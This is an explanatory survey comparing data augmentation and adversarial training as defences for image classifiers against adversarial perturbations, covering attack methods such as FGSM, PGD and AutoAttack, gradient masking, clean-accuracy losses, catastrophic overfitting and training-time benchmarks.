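# Data augmentation and adversarial training as defences against adversarial perturbations: robustness and cost compared

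## Adversarial perturbations, the two defences and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a model that takes the colour values of a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, chosen to make the classifier pick the wrong class. The change is often too faint for a person to see, but a classifier that gets nine in ten ordinary test images right can get almost all of them wrong once an attacker has altered them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists ad-blockers, malware detectors and filters for explicit images among the systems attackers might want to fool.

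Adversarial training is the best-established defence. It computes adversarial perturbations throughout training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. It works, but it multiplies the computing that training needs and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Data augmentation needs far less computing. The training program randomly flips, crops, rotates or recolours each image before it reaches the model. Most people who train image classifiers already do some of this because it improves ordinary accuracy. If augmentation could also give the same protection as adversarial training, perhaps with some help, robust models would take much less computing to train. Whether it can depends a good deal on how one measures protection. Researchers have often measured it poorly, and many published defences looked strong until somebody attacked them properly.

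### One image, and why a faint change is enough

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda that was classified correctly by GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They then shifted every colour value up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes.

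Goodfellow and his co-authors explain why small perturbations can have a large effect by considering a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so n is 3,072. Shifting every value by about 3% of the colour range then moves the sum as far as shifting some 96 values across their full range. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train, so the same attack works on them.

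### What the attacker may change and know

Researchers must define both a "small" perturbation and the attacker before they can test a defence. These definitions form a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In this literature, the attacker usually aims to make the classifier output any wrong class (an untargeted attack). A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class.

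The attacker's capability is given as a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so with colours stored as levels from 0 to 255, an attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 on the same images. This allows an attacker to change a single colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels each. Robust accuracy at ℓ2 128/255 therefore measures resistance to a different set of changes from robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255.

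These budgets are a simplification, since real attackers can rotate an image, put a sticker on a road sign or send a different image altogether. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm budgets describe real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against such limited changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Robustness within a norm budget doesn't show that a model would withstand realistic attacks.

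A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and how the defence works. A black-box attacker knows neither, and can at most submit images and see the scores or class the model returns. Researchers normally test defences against a white-box attacker because a defence that works only while it is secret is of little use, which is also why cryptographers publish their algorithms. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, since the white-box attacker can do anything the black-box attacker can.

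### Two ways to compute a perturbation

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low score. A forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass works out how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. It also gives the gradient with respect to the image, which most attacks use as their starting point. This gradient shows whether slightly increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss.

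The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this gradient once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct class, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss. The attacker runs one forward and one backward pass and keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The attacker then moves every colour value by the full budget in that direction and clips the results to the valid colour range. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of a quarter of the brightness range and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

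FGSM is sure to give the worst possible change when no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere inside the budget. That holds for logistic regression, but in a deep network the signs can change along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly describes the method as built for speed, with no claim to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

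$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The perturbation δ starts at a random point inside the budget. Each step has size α, and "proj" returns the result to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value separately. Suppose a colour value is originally 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. Starting from 100, four upward steps take the value to 108, and a fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient for that value changes sign because the other 3,071 values have changed, the next step lowers the value. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it cannot adjust in this way.

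### Worst case against average

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. Rebuffi and colleagues, who call it the de facto standard for training robust networks, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any allowed change to one image can cause. The formula averages that loss over the training data (the symbol 𝔼) and chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate it. The attack has to run again at every training step, because a perturbation that fooled the model with earlier weights may not fool it with the current ones. This version, which uses PGD against the current model throughout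 training, is called PGD-AT.

An earlier version of adversarial training, in Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, gave equal weight to ordinary images and images perturbed by FGSM. It cut their network's error on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and low error against FGSM is weak evidence of low error against PGD.

Ordinary augmentation has a different inner term. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, write an augmented image as T(x), where T is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set 𝒯. Since the training program draws a new T every time, the model ends up minimising an average over that set:

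$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}} \, L\big(f_\theta(T(x)), y\big) \Big]$$

Adversarial training minimises the maximum loss over a set of changes to the input, while data augmentation minimises the average. The difference matters because a model can do very well on average over a set of changes and still fail badly on the worst of them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. Someone who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and would reasonably report that the system works. An attacker who uses gradients to search for the failure may find it in ten steps.

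The two methods also use different sets of changes. A horizontal flip changes many colour values by much more than 8 levels, so it lies far outside the usual budget, and no standard list of flips, crops and colour shifts contains the faint, image-specific pattern that FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early on that ordinary augmentation uses changes expected in the test images, while adversarial training uses inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally. Low loss on flipped and cropped images therefore puts no mathematical limit on the loss inside an ε-sized box around the original. Augmentation might still help, for instance by pushing the model towards features that small changes disturb less, but this has to be measured. The two methods can also be combined, and most adversarial training includes some random cropping.

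The formulas also show where the extra computation comes from. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass, and augmentation adds only the work of transforming the image. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, as *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) states for its variant of the attack. PGD-AT with K attack steps therefore needs about K + 1 pairs of passes per training step. That makes about eleven pairs for the ten attack steps Rebuffi and colleagues use, and two for a single FGSM step. Measured training times are not proportional to these counts.

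### What a robust accuracy figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may apply any perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, so a published robust accuracy is always the share of images on which a specific attack failed. This figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy because a better attack may succeed on more images, and it can be far too high if the attack was weak.

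Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy against budget size and find that the curves of different models cross. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses a single budget for each norm. When they ranked models at other budgets, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞. A lead of a point or two at 8/255 therefore doesn't show that a model is more robust at other budgets.

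PGD was the usual test for some years, but it also has weaknesses. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a replacement. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers testing their own defences cannot mistune them.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout and can stall if that size is poorly chosen.

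The second attack changes what PGD maximises. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. When the model is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and PGD has no direction to go in. Croce and Hein replace the loss with a ratio of differences between the network's raw class scores z:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

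The denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 makes the model more confident but changes neither its decisions nor this ratio. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores and no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a misclassification. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

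Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. In 48 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. The robust accuracy of the standard PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The most robust CIFAR-10 models all used variations of adversarial training, while the most robust MNIST model was trained to obtain a provable guarantee.

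### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking causes most of the large drops. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as gradients not pointing towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them.

One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's collection kept 79.67% accuracy against their improved PGD on cross-entropy but only 40.22% against the full AutoAttack. Its raw scores were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient came out as zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient and made PGD work, without changing any of the model's decisions. Another model kept 89.48% against PGD on cross-entropy, which on its own would have made it seem the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in existence. Its accuracy fell to 35.82% against Square Attack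 and 0% against all four AutoAttack attacks together.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Standard adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded).

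To do this they built adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Some defences clean up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step on the forward pass and skip it on the backward pass. Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later broke thirteen more published defences, although the people who proposed them had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. AutoAttack is therefore no substitute for it, and Croce and Hein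 themselves offer AutoAttack as a minimum test.

Augmentation during training produces an ordinary network with no cleaning step and no randomness, so the cruder kinds of gradient masking are not built in. Masking can still arise by accident, because training shapes the loss around each image. Some techniques often used with augmentation, especially soft labels, are suspected of shaping the loss in ways that make PGD miss adversarial perturbations.

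Fortunately a faulty test tends to leave traces in the published numbers. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- A many-step attack does less damage than a one-step attack at the same budget. PGD can do whatever FGSM does and then improve on it, so if it comes out weaker it has got stuck or somebody has set it up badly. Wang and colleagues report such a pair for an undefended network on CIFAR-100, a set with a hundred classes: 2.81% accuracy under FGSM and 5.98% under PGD.
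- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has strictly more to work with, so his gradients must be misleading him. The model with 35.82% under Square Attack and 89.48% under gradient-based PGD is an example.
- Accuracy does not fall towards zero as the budget grows. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the colour range an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can tell a grey cat from a grey truck. If the reported accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is at fault.
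- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

These checks take little effort, but people still skip them. The 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" found that two existing tests would have exposed heavy masking in that defence. One was to plot the loss around an image, which showed a surface so spiky that gradient steps were unlikely to make progress. Passing every check proves less than failing one, because Athalye and colleagues do not claim that their list catches every case. The attacker also has an advantage, because the defender has to argue that no successful attack exists and a single one refutes the defence.

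Adversarial training has held up under this kind of testing for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, does not transfer between threat models and reduces clean accuracy. To match it, another method would need the same robust accuracy on the same model, under the same strong attack and perturbation budget.

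## What adversarial training costs in accuracy and computing time

Papers on robust models normally report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but seldom how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. A reader who sees 84% clean accuracy therefore cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models in four of RobustBench's rankings. The robust models were less accurate on average in all four, by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points when compared with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture, and by 4 to 14 points when compared only with those of exactly the same architecture.

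### Accuracy lost on ordinary images

Bunzel's gap is the clean accuracy of the robust model minus the accuracy of an ordinary model, so a negative number means the robust model does worse. The size of the gap depends on the choice of ordinary model. Bunzel used several baselines from Papers with Code, a website that gathers published results: the best model, the median model, the median of the ten best, and the best model published by the same year as the robust model. For a closer comparison, Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture as each robust model.

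| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) | −29.47 |
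| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) | −17.88 |

Bunzel compared 90 of the 186 robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture (direct matches). For another 94, no ordinary accuracy had been published, so Bunzel used a related architecture (proxy matches). For example, many robust CIFAR-10 models use WideResNet-70-16, and Bunzel compared them with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% accuracy after ordinary training. The proxies make little difference to the average on CIFAR-10, and all the ImageNet matches are direct.

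The CIFAR-100 gap of −17.47 points is probably too large. Bunzel gives the most robust CIFAR-100 model a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the ordinary network scored 95.34%. That is exactly the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, and far above the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for another WideResNet on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 accuracies seem to have been used for the CIFAR-100 proxies. The ten direct matches give a gap of −13.96 points, a safer estimate, though from only ten models. *VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint with other errors. One caption puts every CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49% and agree with the accuracies Bunzel quotes for individual models.

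The best ordinary model usually also has a better architecture, which widens its lead over robust models. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.50%, while the WideResNets used in most robust models reach about 95% or 96% after ordinary training. So of the 12 points between the average robust CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary one, about 4.4 come from the architecture and 7.6 from the training. The 7.6 points are the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, though someone choosing a model for a product still faces the full 12-point gap.

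Even the matched gaps are rough, because Bunzel collected the ordinary accuracies from papers and code libraries with different training recipes and did not train the pairs side by side. About a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ and on CIFAR-100 were also trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which probably makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Only two robust models beat their matched counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

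Training against stronger attacks also increases the loss of clean accuracy, and may add very little robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tests the ReBAT method on CIFAR-10 with and without a larger perturbation budget (such as 10/255) in the later part of training. The larger budget raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%.

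### Is the loss inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether a better training method could avoid this loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the best-known argument that sometimes no method can. They constructed a simple task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which every input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

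The strong feature x₁ gives the right class with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature is random noise with its mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the right class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature alone is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time.

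If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, the average moves to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and the same classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task faces the same choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

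$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p at 95%, this comes to 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one. An attacker can create that contradiction in any input, which leads the classifier to the wrong answer. More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

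Tsipras and colleagues also tested the popular idea that adversarial training is the strongest form of data augmentation. With small training sets, it did raise clean accuracy as augmentation does, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added training images, and with the full training sets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

Another well-known account of the trade-off comes from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It splits the error under attack into two parts:

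$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly until an attacker pushes them over the decision boundary. For the average CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in Bunzel's table, a robust error of 46.56% consists of 12.51% ordinary error and 34.05% boundary error. TRADES trains on a weighted sum of two terms. One penalises wrong answers on ordinary images, and the other penalises differences between the model's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. A larger weight on the second term favours robustness over clean accuracy. The equation doesn't show that a trade-off has to exist, because it allows both errors to be small.

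In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real images have the problem that Tsipras and colleagues built into their task. If a loss of accuracy is unavoidable, some images from different classes should lie so close together that an attacker can turn one into the other. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class in four datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212 of the colour range, or about 54 of 255 levels. An attacker with the usual budget can move each image by only 8 levels, which is too little to make the two meet. The other datasets gave similar results, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images in two of them.

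They then prove that such separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that measures the distance from an image to every class and picks the closest will be right on every image, even after any change smaller than r. However, this classifier requires every possible image of each class, while a training set contains only a sample, and the proof gives no way of training it.

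Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the difference. The three most robust methods they tested all did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to two of those methods narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and raised both clean and robust accuracy on test images.

The two results are compatible. The noise in Tsipras and colleagues' task has no upper limit, so its classes overlap, while the classes in standard image sets seem not to. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which adversarial training removes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes a similar explanation to Ilyas and colleagues, and notes that others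 have eased the trade-off by adding unlabelled images.

Nakkiran proposed that the loss of accuracy comes from classifiers that are too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a result that supports this for tasks with two classes. If the classifier can take any shape, the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the best ordinary one, or within a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth. This only limits how far the boundary moves, so clean accuracy could still fall noticeably if many images lie near it. The version of the result for finite data also requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) samples, where d is the number of input values. Taken literally, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that number has more than 6,900 digits.

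On this evidence, a classifier that is both robust and fully accurate probably exists for CIFAR-10, but nobody knows how to train one. If poor generalisation causes much of the loss of accuracy, more varied training images might reduce that loss. Augmentation would then be useful within adversarial training, even if it cannot replace adversarial training.

### Replacing many gradient steps with one

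PGD-AT with ten attack steps needs about eleven pairs of forward and backward passes per update, and most attempts to speed up adversarial training reduce that number.

Free adversarial training (Shafahi et al., 2019) computes its attack steps in passes that training needs anyway. One backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the image. PGD-AT uses only the image gradient while computing a perturbation, whereas Free adversarial training uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation after every pass. As Pan and Yao (2026) explain in *FastAT Benchmark*, it goes through each small batch several times in a row, so the perturbation still gets several steps.

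Wong, Rice and Kolter went down to a single step in 2020 with a method that goes by the name FGSM-RS (the RS stands for "random start"). It picks a random point η inside the perturbation budget, computes the gradient there and takes one step of size α:

$$\delta = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

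Each training update then takes one forward and one backward pass for the attack, and another of each for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' original FGSM training takes the same number of passes and differs mainly in starting the attack from the unaltered image. The random start was added because FGSM training without it tends to fail in a peculiar way.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's accuracy under PGD drops to almost nothing partway through training while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. The drop often happens within one epoch (one pass through the training images). Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed such a collapse by training a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saving its weights every 100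 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone monitoring only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have missed the collapse.

The fixed length of the FGSM step seems to cause much of this collapse. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different lengths. The model, trained with steps of 8/255, withstood a step of 6/255 but did badly against one of 2/255. Because FGSM always moves each input the same distance during training, a network can lower its training loss by classifying the end point correctly while leaving the points along the way unprotected. PGD takes shorter steps and finds those points.

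*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a warning sign of the collapse. While the model is still robust, a few perturbed training images already have a lower loss than the originals, although the attack is supposed to raise it. After the collapse, the attack no longer does anything useful and the model is in effect training on ordinary images, which would also explain why clean accuracy goes up.

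Pan looked at why training doesn't repair the damage. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, and tested points on the straight line between them. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% of its level along the line, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so almost nothing pushes the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation. It likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a trigger pattern in the image. The explanations overlap, and none is generally accepted.

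A weak test can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step PGD attack was breaking the model. This is the kind of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

Many remedies change where the single step starts. A random start makes the perturbations land in different places, so the network can't as easily protect just one of them. N-FGSM draws its noise from a range wider than the perturbation budget and omits the final clipping. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits this with preventing the collapse. FGSM-PGI uses information about earlier gradients to set its starting point, and storing that information takes memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Pan and Yao measured a peak of 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for plain FGSM training.

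Other remedies regularise the training loss by adding a penalty to it. GradAlign penalises the model when the gradients at two nearby points differ in direction. If the direction were the same everywhere inside the perturbation budget, one step would find the worst perturbation and PGD's extra steps would be unnecessary. But the penalty is slow to compute. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds to train, compared with 28,575 seconds for PGD-AT, the method it is meant to replace. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs for ordinary and perturbed images, and LIET removes information about the correct label during training.

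Teymourian and colleagues adjust the length of the step instead. Their method, SORA, compares the image gradient g before the step with the gradient g′ after it:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^{\top} g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

If the step leaves the gradient unchanged, v equals 1 and SORA uses the longest allowed step, α_max. If many entries of the gradient change sign, v is lower, and with the paper's settings the next steps get shorter once v falls below about 0.68. Each colour value then gets a random step between zero and α*. Training already computes nearly everything needed for v, so SORA adds very little time.

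### Training times under equal conditions

The papers that introduced these methods used different networks, training lengths and data, so their reported times are hard to compare. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented more than twenty methods in one program. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the closely related PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs, used no extra data, and cropped and flipped the training images in the same way. They ran each method with three random seeds and kept the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10 on images held back from training.

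The table compares PGD-AT (with weight averaging) to LIET, FGSM-RS-CS (a version of FGSM-RS designed to converge more smoothly) and, on Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM. The last column shows PGD-AT's time divided by the other method's time on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT, averaged | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 1 |
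| | LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 2.7 |
| | FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT, averaged | 57.62% | 26.90% | 7,015 s | 1 |
| | LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 2,344 s | 3.0 |
| | FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 26.20% | 1,878 s | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-AT, averaged | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 s | 1 |
| | LIET | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 s | 2.5 |
| | FGSM-RS-CS | 43.63% | 18.74% | 10,000 s | 2.9 |
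| | N-FGSM | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 s | 3.5 |

On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 37% as long as PGD-AT and comes within half a point of its robust accuracy. FGSM-RS-CS takes only 26% as long but loses nearly two points. The time savings are similar on the harder datasets, but LIET loses about 7 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 3 on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM offers a better trade-off on Tiny-ImageNet, where it loses a point of robust accuracy and little more than half a point of clean accuracy. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET, so it would be good for somebody else to repeat their comparison. Their code is public.

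Weight averaging matters more here than most of the single-step methods' refinements. Without it, PGD-AT reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in 6,954 seconds. Averaging added six points and increased the time by about 1%. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but their tables list PGD-AT both with and without it. They conclude that single-step methods can surpass PGD-AT, but much of the lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comes from comparing those methods with the version that lacks averaging.

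This benchmark doesn't include a time for ordinary training, but plain FGSM training, which uses two pairs of forward and backward passes per update, took 1,996 seconds on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training uses one pair, so it would probably take around 1,000 seconds on the same machine. By this estimate, PGD-AT would take about seven times as long as ordinary training, and the fastest single-step methods about twice as long. A defence that relied on augmentation alone could therefore save at most about half the time of a good single-step method, even if the augmentation took no time.

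### How the attack and the dataset change the ranking

A fast defence can seem more robust than it is when tested only with PGD. SSAT, a single-step method that Kim, Lee and Lee published in 2021, trained on CIFAR-10 in 2,121 seconds and kept 84.80% clean accuracy and 52.40% accuracy under PGD-10. Plain PGD-AT took more than three times as long and reached only 48.35% under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, however, SSAT fell to 38.33%, six points below plain PGD-AT. Running PGD for more steps wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because SSAT still had 51.46% accuracy after 50 steps.

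A smaller difference of this kind can reverse the ranking of two good methods. LIET beat averaged PGD-AT under PGD-10, 56.69% to 55.05%, but lost to it under AutoAttack.

Averages over a few runs can also hide failures. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss surface, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Three runs would give those numbers if two ended near 47% and one near 3%. NuAT reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100, little more than half of what LIET achieved there. Repeating a failed run or searching for new settings soon uses up the time saved by single-step training, and the published training times don't include that work.

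Teymourian and colleagues found worse failures outside the usual test sets. On PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, the single-step methods N-FGSM and AAER had only 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. SORA had 35.54%, with the same settings the researchers used for it on every other dataset. They searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large drop elsewhere. The differences were much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM reached 15.52%, AAER 17.18% and SORA 18.56%.

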